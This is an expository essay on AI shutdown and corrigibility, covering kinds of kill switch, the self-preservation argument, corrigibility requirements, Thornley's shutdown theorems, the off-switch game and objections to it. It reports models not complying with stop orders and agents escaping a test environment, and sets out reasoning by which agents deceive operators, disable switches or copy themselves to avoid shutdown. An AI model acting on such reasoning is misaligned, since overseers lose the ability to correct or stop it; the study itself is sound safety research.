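# Whether people could reliably switch off a powerful AI system, and what makes a shutdown hold

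## What switching off an AI system means, and the argument that it keeps us safe

In AI safety, a shutdown means stopping an AI system from running. The system may be a program working on one task, a model that millions of people use, or an unfinished training run. People often respond to warnings that advanced AI could cause a disaster by saying that we can always turn it off, as *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) noted. Heads of government now use this argument too. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) quoted President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them".

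The argument that switching off an AI system keeps us safe has a lot of merit, because AI systems run on machines that somebody owns and that need electricity. But "turning it off" can mean several quite different acts, and whether any of them keeps people safe depends on much more than the switch.

### Where an AI system runs

The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Its developer trains it on a vast number of examples, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the output. The weights are stored in a file, which does nothing by itself. To run a copy of the model, somebody loads the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which do the arithmetic for each reply. A company with many customers runs many copies at once from the same weights, usually in more than one data centre.

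The customer's phone only sends the question and displays the answer, so turning it off doesn't stop the AI system, as If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* points out. The operator, meaning the person or organisation able to stop the system, is usually the developer or the company that hosts it. But some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can then run the model on their own machines, so there may be thousands of operators who have never heard of each other.

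An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The software sends the task to a running copy of the model, which returns text that may include a request to run a command or send an email. The software carries out the request and sends back the result, the model produces its next request, and the loop repeats. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how legal systems halt dangerous machinery, law professor Perez (2026) stresses that the model doesn't carry out any of these actions itself. An email goes out only if the program that holds the email account sends it. That program can run far from the model. A coding agent's software often runs on a programmer's laptop while the model runs in its developer's data centre, and the files being changed may belong to another company.

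People can therefore stop an agent at the model or at the program. The program is ordinary software, and Perez argues that ordinary measures, such as revoking a credential (a password or digital key), closing an account or cutting a connection, will stop it whatever the model produces. This is probably the best technical point in favour of the off-switch argument, and people discussing rogue machines tend to overlook it. The argument assumes that someone knows which programs to stop and which credentials to revoke. In a deployed system, several programs usually share the work, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing agents by contract, repeats the observation that an agent may have sub-agents, each of which must also be stopped.

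### What people can switch off

Five acts go by the name of switching off. They differ in what they leave running and in whether anyone can undo them.

| What people switch off | What stops | What remains | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Work on its task | The model, other agents, and the effects of what the agent has already done | Yes, by restarting it |
| An agent's access | Its use of certain accounts, tools or networks | The agent itself, which may go on running without them | Yes, by issuing new credentials |
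| A model's availability to users | Replies to customers | The weights, and any copies running inside the company or elsewhere | Yes, by restoring the service |
| A training run | Further changes to the weights | Saved versions, and models already in use | Yes, from the last saved version |
| The weights | Any new running copy made from that file | Other copies of the file, and the means to train again | No, unless another copy survives |

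An operator can stop a single agent in two ways. The first is to send it a message telling it to stop, which works only if the model complies. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried this on seven models, and none complied in every scenario. The second is to end the agent's loop from outside, which doesn't require the model to comply. OpenShell, a system for running agents from the chip maker NVIDIA, keeps each agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off working environment. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, restarting a sandbox invalidates the agent's old credentials, and deleting it prevents a frozen agent from resuming.

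In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from all users. It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. The models could return within three weeks because their weights had existed throughout.

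Halting training and deleting weights have come up more often in promises and legal orders than in emergencies. Hastings-Woodhouse noted in 2024 that Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to halt training, or even delete weights, if the company could not meet certain safety and security standards. Perez points out that courts and agencies can already order a model deleted. But deletion is final only if every copy is deleted, including any held by partners or stolen. Even then, a developer that keeps its data and methods can pay to train a similar model.

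An operator who can restart a model next week risks fairly little by stopping it on thin evidence, so a reversible shutdown is easier to order. It is also easier to abandon, because the operator can change their mind. Deletion prevents that, but because it is permanent, few people will order it in a hurry.

Any of these acts can also be narrow or broad. *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), points out that people can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre, and block one network address or a great many. Someone other than the developer may have technical control at each level. Broader stops do more collateral damage. Public debate mostly uses "kill switch" for all of these without distinguishing them. According to Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require developers of advanced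 AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Those are three different abilities. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complained that lawmakers had left it dangerously unclear what such a switch shuts off and who activates it.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the claim that we are safe because we can always turn it off rests on five premises:

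1. People notice the danger in time.
2. Someone with the power to stop the system gives the order.
3. The order reaches everything that is running.
4. The system does not prevent the shutdown.
5. The shutdown stays in force for as long as needed, and does not cause worse harm than it averts.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) states the assumption more briefly: people can identify the dangerous activity in time, localise it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. This version leaves unstated the assumptions that somebody will decide to act and that the system will not interfere. Those two should be listed separately because much of the dispute is about them.

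A shutdown's trigger is the evidence or event that justifies ordering it. Shutdown resistance is any behaviour by an AI system that prevents or delays its own shutdown, even if the system has nothing like a wish to survive. A system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it or turn it off.

The argument needs all five premises to hold, which makes it weaker than it sounds. If each premise had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 59 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is only illustrative, and for many systems the real chances are far better.

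Suppose a shop's customer-service chatbot, running on the shop's own servers, starts giving strangers other people's addresses. Customers complain within the hour. The engineer on duty is allowed to take the chatbot down without asking anyone, and loses little by doing so. Every copy runs on a handful of machines that the engineer can list. The chatbot only produces text and cannot control the servers. While it is off, customers telephone instead, and nobody presses for its return until the shop has fixed the fault. All five premises hold without any clever engineering. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research institute RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." Most AI systems that businesses run today are probably closer to this example than to the cases in the literature on catastrophe.

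Even here, people can make mistakes. In 2016 Microsoft released an experimental chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users quickly learned to make it produce offensive posts. Microsoft turned it off after 16 hours. A week later the company accidentally put it back online during testing, and Tay posted about drugs before it was taken down again. The harm was slight, but carelessness alone had undone the shutdown.

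Perez imagines a hard case in which an agent allocates electricity in a country that gets most of its drinking water from desalination plants. The agent diverts power to its own computing, and the plants shut down. Perez points out that stopping the agent does not bring the plants back. Restarting them takes days, and the population has no other water supply in the meantime. Small changes to the story can make any one of the five premises false while the other four remain true.

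Suppose the agent diverts a little power each day, and each move looks like ordinary balancing of the grid. Nobody sees a reason to stop it until the reservoirs are low, though a stop would have worked on any earlier day. If the engineers do spot the diversion at once, the directors of the grid company might ask for one more day of data because they expect a stop to cause blackouts. If the directors give the order within minutes, the supplier might stop the copy in its own data centre but forget a standby copy that another firm hosts. Even if everyone acts promptly with a full list of copies, the agent could use administrator rights over the operators' accounts to lock them out before they can carry out the order. And if the shutdown succeeds but the country has no water, ministers would come under pressure to restart the agent with the fault still in it.

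The water shortage, at least, is realistic. Perez notes that a bacterial bloom shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity in early September 2026, with no AI involved.

People can also notice a danger without knowing what to switch off. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing a large group of agents when they broke out of their test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI needed four more days to trace it to its own agents. During those four days, nobody could have said with confidence which system to shut down.

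Someone in that position might consider turning off every computer. *Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024), an essay on evolution and computing, rejects this because if we turned off all the world's computers this second, the reader would probably be dead within a month. This is a weak argument against stopping one faulty system, which does not require turning off every computer. It is stronger if a dangerous system has spread and people cannot tell which computers it is on.

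### From Turing's remark to Newman's question

The off switch entered the discussion early, as a passing example. On 15 May 1951, BBC radio's Third Programme broadcast *Can digital computers think?*, a talk by the mathematician Alan Turing. Near the end, Turing turned to what he called the irrational arguments against thinking machines, chiefly that people do not like the idea. He said a machine might come to think more intelligently than we do, and that even if we could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species. He was talking about human pride rather than proposing a safety measure, and he did not consider whether turning off the power would work.

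Sixty-five years later, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quoted the passage in *The Off-Switch Game* and asked how hard it would be to do what Turing described. Some people had argued that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to preserve itself. Others replied that a machine has reason enough to resist because it cannot finish its task once it is off. The Berkeley researchers modeled the dispute as a small mathematical game in which a human can press an off switch and a robot can disable it, which shifted the doubt to whether the machine would allow the shutdown.

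*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a 2023 essay by the software engineer Steve Newman on his blog Second Thoughts, grants that an off switch might not work, but asks instead whether anyone would use it. Newman was responding to events at OpenAI, where the board had just dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him under pressure. He expected the people in charge of an AI system to be just as reluctant and just as easy to overrule. One reader replied that a shutdown would work if they had an actual reason for it.

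### Dependable shutdown

People who doubt the off-switch argument generally accept that operators can cut the power to a computer, but they doubt that anyone can count on a shutdown. A shutdown is dependable if the operator would order it when the danger warrants it, carry it out in time, and keep it in force for as long as needed. This depends on people and procedures as well as equipment, so testing the switch alone cannot show that a shutdown is dependable.

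Perez gives an example of a machine that anyone could stop at any moment, but whose shutdown was still not dependable. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. An employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

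"When the danger warrants it" also rules out the opposite fault of shutting down too readily. A false alarm is a shutdown ordered against a danger that would not have materialised. Acting early means accepting some false alarms, but an operator who stops a hospital's systems at every rumour does harm each time and may find that staff stop obeying. "As long as needed" has no definite meaning until somebody has settled the restoration conditions, which set out what the operator must show before the system may run again.

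## Why a capable system might resist being switched off

Most theoretical work on switching off AI concerns the fourth premise, that the system does not prevent the shutdown. There is little reason to doubt this premise for ordinary software. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind that has no information about its off switch and no way to interfere with it. Whether MuZero stops therefore depends only on what people want. Some agents may have both the information and the means to interfere, and whether they stop could also depend on what they are trying to achieve.

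When researchers say such agents have goals and preferences, they mean that the agents act as if they had them, reliably choosing some outcomes over others. The arguments don't require the agents to be conscious or afraid.

### The self-preservation argument

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, Omohundro gave the example of a robot built to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so if it chooses whatever actions lead to the most chess, it will try to stop people from turning it off.

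*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) puts the argument more cautiously. An agent pursues its final goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals because they help with something else. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that a few instrumental goals, including survival, would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom found Omohundro's word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People don't have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but most do it because failing to would interfere with other things they want.

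The best-known example comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2016 Scientific American article, *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Russell reduced the example to a toy model in a 2019 exchange with other AI researchers, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee, a human has some chance of switching it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off.

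Russell is right about the toy model. If the human has a 1 per cent chance of switching the robot off, a robot that leaves the human alone delivers the coffee 99 times in 100, while one that presses the button to prevent the shutdown delivers it every time. But pressing the button has no downside in this model. If reaching for it carried a 2 per cent chance of spilling the coffee, the robot would do better to leave the human alone.

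For agents in general, the argument needs four premises:

1. The agent chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve its goals.
2. It expects those goals to go better if it keeps running.
3. It has some way of making a shutdown less likely.
4. By the same goals, interfering costs less than the shutdown would.

Omohundro and Bostrom mostly defend the second premise. It is plausible for open-ended goals, such as playing as much chess as possible, but much less plausible for a task that is nearly finished or that another system would complete just as well. Bostrom limited the claim to goals that extend some way into the future and to "a fairly wide range of conditions". He also noted that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so an agent may have little reason to protect any particular copy. Duplicates would still make shutdown harder, because the operator would have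 to find them.

Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the agent has a reason to resist, and other reasons may outweigh it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to study what agents would choose if their desires were picked at random. Among other biases, Gallow found that such agents are more likely, though not certain, to make choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve their existing desires. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), a partial defence of instrumental convergence, concludes that the thesis is more likely to predict what agents do if they have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. On that view, the argument is more informative about a system that could put itself permanently beyond anyone's control than about one that could delay its operator by a minute.

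### What a corrigible system would have to do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, treated the self-preservation argument as a design problem. They asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent that has no incentive to resist correction, and they set four requirements for a corrigible system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
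2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

The first requirement is not enough by itself, because an agent that would obey any order to stop could still falsify its records so that nobody sees a reason to give one.

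Soares and colleagues rejected the idea of penalising the agent for deception and for blocking the button. They argued that the agent would still have a reason to mislead its programmers, and that the penalty would push it to look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to offset the heating coil. They wanted an agent that never looks for ways around the penalty.

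Another remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when the programmers press the button, but it is difficult to set the size of the reward. Suppose that carrying on with its work is worth 10 units to the agent, and that it expects the programmers to press the button with a probability of 50 per cent. By deceiving them it can cut that probability to 10 per cent, but the effort reduces the value of its work to 9. If the reward for shutting down is *r*, honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*r* on average, and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*r*. Deception is therefore worth more to the agent whenever *r* is below 7.75.

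A reward that is too high creates the opposite problem. If the same effort could instead raise the probability of a press to 90 per cent, the agent would make that effort whenever *r* was above 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved more generally that when an agent can influence the button by giving up some of its work, a low enough reward gives it an incentive to prevent the press, and a high enough reward gives it an incentive to cause the press. They considered the incentive to cause a press potentially very dangerous, because an agent that cannot press the button itself might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it.

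In this example, any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe. The range exists only because the system loses some value by deceiving the programmers. If it could influence them without losing any, the only safe reward would be exactly 10, the value of carrying on.

### Thornley's first theorem

These results cover agents that maximise a single numerical score. Thornley proved a similar result for a wider class of agents. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause that press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Without the last condition the problem would be easy, since an agent that never does anything is safe to switch off. Such an agent would also be useless, and Thornley worries that developers who can't make an agent both useful and safe to switch off will choose usefulness.

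The theorem concerns a moment when the agent has three options. It can leave the button alone, in which case it expects a press with probability *g*. It can try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to *f*, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to *h*. If somebody presses the button, the agent shuts down at once; otherwise it carries on. The agent's choice changes how likely each outcome is but not what follows it.

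Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. In plain words:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on what other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges its present options by what it predicts it would do next.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. It is indifferent between two histories that differ only in that respect.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it does not mind shifting probability from one to the other.
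- Its preferences are consistent in order. If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a lower one.

Given these assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers to shut down will reliably try to get it pressed.

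The proof begins with the third assumption. Since the agent does not care about tampering in itself, it values shutting down the same whether it tried to prevent the press or left the button alone, and the same is true of carrying on. With the fourth and fifth assumptions, this means that the agent compares the same two outcomes whichever action it takes. Looking one step ahead, it treats the three actions as gambles on those outcomes with different odds. By the last assumption, it chooses the gamble with the best odds of the outcome it prefers, and leaving the button alone never offers the best odds.

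Suppose an agent's goal is to discover facts, and it expects to discover 10 more if it keeps running. It can take one of three actions, which lead to the shutdown button being pressed with probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The table gives the average value of each action, measured in facts, for an agent that places no value on shutting down and for one that values shutting down as much as discovering 12 facts.

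| Action | Probability of a press | Value if shutting down is worth 0 | Value if shutting down is worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent the press | 10% | 9 | 10.2 |
| Leave the button alone | 50% | 5 | 11 |
| Cause the press | 90% | 1 | 11.8 |

The first agent tries to prevent the press and the second tries to cause it. The size of the preference makes no difference, because the theorem assumes that an agent gives up nothing by interfering. The first agent would try to prevent the press even if it expected to discover only one more fact.

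The theorem connects a preference to an action, but it does not establish that any real agent has the preference. Thornley's second theorem addresses this by arguing that a useful agent can rarely be indifferent between a short run and a long one. For runs of the same length, a useful fact-finder should prefer five facts to four. If it is indifferent between a short run with three facts and a long run with three facts, it must prefer a long run with four facts to a short run with three. If each run can yield anything from zero to five facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* generalizes this reasoning to show that an agent cannot be indifferent between a shutdown and each of two other outcomes if it prefers one of those outcomes to the other. The result also assumes that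 the agent ranks any two outcomes as better, worse or exactly equal. Some designs for accepting shutdown work by giving up this assumption.

A third theorem covers cases where interfering requires a sacrifice, which could deter the coffee robot. Thornley argues that a useful agent must be patient enough to give up something now for more later, and that such an agent will sometimes give something up to keep itself running. His fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. If it also doesn't mind whether it shuts down immediately after finding the 50 or spends one idle step first, it will forgo the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it discovering the 101. A less patient agent would give up less to stay on, but it would also be worse at any work that takes time to produce results.

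### Thorstad's objections

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that neither Thornley's theorem nor the informal argument behind it shows that people would be unable to stop an AI system from causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent loss). He does not dispute Thornley's proof.

Thorstad first objects to the premise that an agent's goals go better if it keeps running. An agent may have many goals, some of which may concern people's wishes, so staying on could help with one goal and damage another. To conclude that the agent would resist being switched off, we would have to specify its goals and how it weighs them against each other. This seems right to me about examples with a single goal, and few developers would deliberately build a robot that valued only coffee.

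Even a system that is concerned for people may not defer to them. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent whose goal was to maximise everyone's internal satisfaction. It might work out that drugging people does this best, and it would then resist attempts to stop the drugging by switching it off.

The second objection is that even if agents with a wide range of goals avoid shutdown in a wide range of situations, they may not avoid it when their actions would lead to catastrophe, as the argument for existential risk requires. A catastrophe would set back many goals, so an agent might resist an interruption to routine work but still stop to prevent a catastrophe. This is a good objection to inferring extinction from shutdown resistance. It matters less to operators who want a dependable shutdown, because they also need to stop agents that leak medical records or cut off a city's water. An agent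 might also fail to recognise that it was causing a catastrophe and treat the shutdown order as a routine interruption.

Thorstad's third objection partly answers that last worry, because an order to stop gives the agent new information. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has picked up on a walk than not, but prefers to drop it once he asks. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes only preferences that don't depend on such a request. He therefore adds a step to the model in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it chooses what to do about the button.

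The request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the fact-finder also cares about people, and counts a disaster as a loss of 1,000 facts. Before the request, it sees no risk in carrying on and expects to gain 10 facts. If the request convinces it that carrying on has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the expected loss is 20 facts, which is more than the expected gain, so it does better by shutting down. Thornley's theorem still applies to this agent, but now implies that the agent will help bring about the shutdown.

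A shutdown request can also change what it means for an agent to tamper with its shutdown button. An agent that cares about respecting people's preferences may be indifferent to tampering when nobody has asked it to stop, but averse to it once somebody has. Such an agent violates Thornley's third assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Thornley considered training agents to be averse to tampering, but saw two ways this could fail. An agent repeatedly rewarded for letting a person reach the button may learn never to interfere with a shutdown, or it may learn only not to block people's way. In that second case, it could still hide its behaviour, argue misleadingly against a shutdown, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that don't respond to the real one. The aversion might also be too weak, holding throughout training but giving way when the agent finds an opportunity to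 achieve its goals to an unprecedented extent. In 2024, Thornley judged that nobody understood AI systems well enough to rule out either fault.

Thorstad replies that developers need to train this specific aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore people who beg it to stop. Thornley argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what we want, but Thorstad thinks this falls far short of showing that an agent would care so little about people. He gives the example of his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but will not eat him.

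Thornley's side can also answer that the dog's second preference takes effect only when somebody speaks. An agent that can predict the order may be able to act before it comes, for instance by keeping its operators from learning anything that would make them give it. Similarly, a dog that has learned what "drop it" means may start eating things behind a bush. Thorstad's statement of the problem requires that the agent not prevent shutdown requests, but his added step gives the human the chance to make the request before the agent acts. Thorstad could reply that an agent with real respect for people would not deceive them either. That may be true, but it depends on the agent's goals, and the effect of a request on its preferences does not establish it.

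How much the order changes the agent's beliefs also depends on how far the agent trusts the person who gives it. An agent that is certain of its goal and its own judgement can treat the order as a mistake. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that agents have a reason to resist human override, but acknowledges that this argument assumes the agent treats its goal as settled, and that the conclusion can reverse without that assumption. The result of the off-switch game also depends on whether the agent treats its goal as settled. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that we should expect settled goals in practice, but it also describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that training could make corrigibility stable by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance.

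Many different goals can lead to the same behaviour in training, so an agent may learn a goal its developers did not intend. In one known case, developers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a game level, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar assumed that training picks at random among all the goals that fit the agent's training behaviour. They then considered an entirely new situation where the agent could shut down or carry on. Shutting down earns its reward once, whereas the agent can return to some other states again and again. If there are *n* such states and the agent gives enough weight to the future, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals lead it to avoid shutdown, or nine in ten when *n* is nine. Thorstad objects to the random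 choice, which Krakovna and Kramar had themselves listed as a simplifying assumption. He argues that AI models carry what they learn into new situations, just as a person who has learned not to steal will not steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. His objection is strong enough that nobody should read nine in ten as a forecast, although the coin example shows that agents do sometimes learn the wrong lesson.

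Thornley and Thorstad also set different burdens of proof. Thornley looks for reasons to be confident that an agent will not interfere with its off switch and finds none, while Thorstad looks for reasons to be confident that an agent will resist while causing a catastrophe and finds the evidence too thin. Both can be right, because neither estimates how likely resistance is. For somebody estimating the risk of extinction, Thorstad's objections are a reason to give these theorems less weight. But an operator who has to count on a shutdown needs evidence that the agent would stop, and a lack of proof that it would resist does not provide that. It would help the operator to have evidence on whether trained systems extend the deference they learned in ordinary situations to unfamiliar ones, and on what they do when they have grounds to think the order is mistaken.

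## When a machine has reason to accept a shutdown order

An agent that doubts whether its plan is good may gain a lot from an order to stop, because the person stopping it could be preventing a mistake. The off-switch game is a way to calculate when that gain is large enough for the agent to leave its off switch enabled.

### The off-switch game

The game has one robot, one person and one plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's only aim is to bring about what the person values, but that it doesn't know how good or bad the plan would be for them. The robot moves first and has three options:

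- It can act at once, leaving the person no chance to stop it. Disabling the off switch is one way to do this.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait. It tells the person what it plans to do, and the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 with a probability of 0.9 and −20 with a probability of 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 on average. If the person can always tell a good plan from a bad one, they stop the plan only when it is bad, so waiting for their decision is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 on average.

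The same reasoning works with any numbers. A person who judges perfectly replaces every bad outcome with 0 and leaves every good outcome unchanged, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting is better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad, even if the robot is almost certain the plan is good.

The robot benefits only because the person's choice depends on the plan. If lightning switched the robot off one time in ten regardless of its plan, staying exposed would be worth only 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, and the robot would do better to protect itself.

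People fall somewhere between perfect judges and lightning. Let *e* be the chance that the person judges wrongly, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 20 = 9 − 11*e*

This drops below 7 once *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Above that point, the robot serves the person's own values better by bypassing the person. Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch.

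They assumed a milder form of human error, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. That may be too optimistic here, because the plans with the most at stake can also be the hardest to judge.

How often people seem to be wrong also depends on how developers question them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) point out that developers commonly train models by making people choose the better of two answers. Somebody who can't rank the two may pick one today and the other tomorrow. A robot would take this inconsistency for error and have less reason to wait for that person's judgement. Benavoli and colleagues would let people say that they can't compare the two answers.

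Making the robot doubt itself more isn't enough to solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that beyond a certain point, extra doubt makes the robot less useful, and that the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that the person is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, investigate for itself, and then decide.

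### What an order tells the robot

The robot does better to wait than to act only if an order to stop would convince it that its plan can be expected to do more harm than good. The plan in the example breaks even when the chance that it is bad is one in three, since 2/3 × 10 = 1/3 × 20. The robot initially puts that chance at one in ten. For an order to raise it to one in three, the person must be at least 4.5 times as likely to give the order when the plan is bad as when it is good. Someone who errs 18 per cent of the time is about that reliable.

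This robot therefore treats a shutdown order only as evidence that something is wrong. The reader told Newman that a shutdown would work if people had an actual reason for it. That may or may not be true of people, but it fits this robot well.

Suppose the person is wrong a quarter of the time. If they order the robot to stop without giving a reason, it raises its estimate of the probability that the plan is bad from 10 to 25 per cent. The plan is still worth 2.5 on average, so a robot free to choose would carry on. Now suppose the person also names a specific fault, which people can do in 80 per cent of justified stops but only 40 per cent of mistaken ones. The robot's estimate rises to 40 per cent, the plan is worth −2 on average, and the robot stops.

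The robot has more reason to accept a shutdown order that names a fault, because naming one is harder when nothing is wrong. A phrase that could accompany any order, such as "for safety reasons", would add nothing. The reason has to be clear enough for the robot to check, and the robot has to find it credible. A careful procedure for deciding when to give the order would also help, because it would make mistaken orders rarer.

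### Neth's objection

The philosopher Sven Neth argues that none of this guarantees deference. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5 if Rob can be certain of getting a truthful answer. But Rob might mishear Alice, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking.

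Rob tolerates much less error than the robot in the earlier example because he has little to gain by asking. Greater confidence also makes a robot less tolerant of error. If the earlier robot were 99 per cent sure that its plan was good, instead of 90 per cent, it would bypass anyone who erred more than about 2 per cent of the time. Neth points out that for any human error rate above zero, a robot can be confident enough not to defer.

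One could reply that a well-informed robot shouldn't defer to someone who is more likely to be wrong. *The Veto Variable* cites a supporting result by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Neth accepts that the robot is rational by its own standards, but thinks its refusal to defer defeats the purpose of the game. Designers were supposed to be able to avoid specifying the right goal because the robot would defer to people. If deference depends on what the robot initially believes about people's preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right, which is presumably just as hard. A robot with strange beliefs could treat a sound order as a slip of the tongue. For example, it might be so sure of a plan to stop climate change that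 it goes ahead without asking and permanently turns the sky orange.

Asking for someone's opinion is also different from deferring to it. When Rob defers, he gives up the option of booking after Alice says no. If he could keep that option, he would never lose by listening to her, but he might not act on her answer. If there were a 2 per cent chance that her answer was misleading, he would book the hotel whatever she said. Operators could therefore have an agent that always consults them but that they can't stop.

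Neth also argues that a robot might choose not to listen. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but the proof assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Real machines can also only approximate exact belief revision, because it is so demanding, and a machine that allows for its own errors will sometimes have reason to turn down free information.

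Benavoli and colleagues reply to objections like these that approximate methods still work better than ignoring uncertainty, and that a model can allow for human error from the start. Both approaches make deference more likely in ordinary cases, but they don't restore the guarantee. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that a robot and a person with the same goals may still disagree about whether to stop if they have different beliefs about the world.

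### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Other designs try to make a machine stop regardless of what it thinks of the order. By Thornley's theorem, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent its shutdown, so he wants to remove that preference. His proposed agent would have preferences between runs of the same length but none between a longer run and a shorter one.

Thornley's agent has no preference between a shorter and a longer run, which is different from ranking them as exactly equal. An agent that ranked them equal would choose the longer run if it offered one extra coin, whereas Thornley's agent would still choose at random. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, his agent never gives anything up to change how long it runs.

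In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) first trained simple agents this way in gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves from square to square. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their gridworlds contain coins and a button that delays the agent's shutdown. The agent gets less reward for a run length it has already chosen often, so it does best by varying the length. Whatever length it chooses, it gets more reward for collecting more of the coins within reach.

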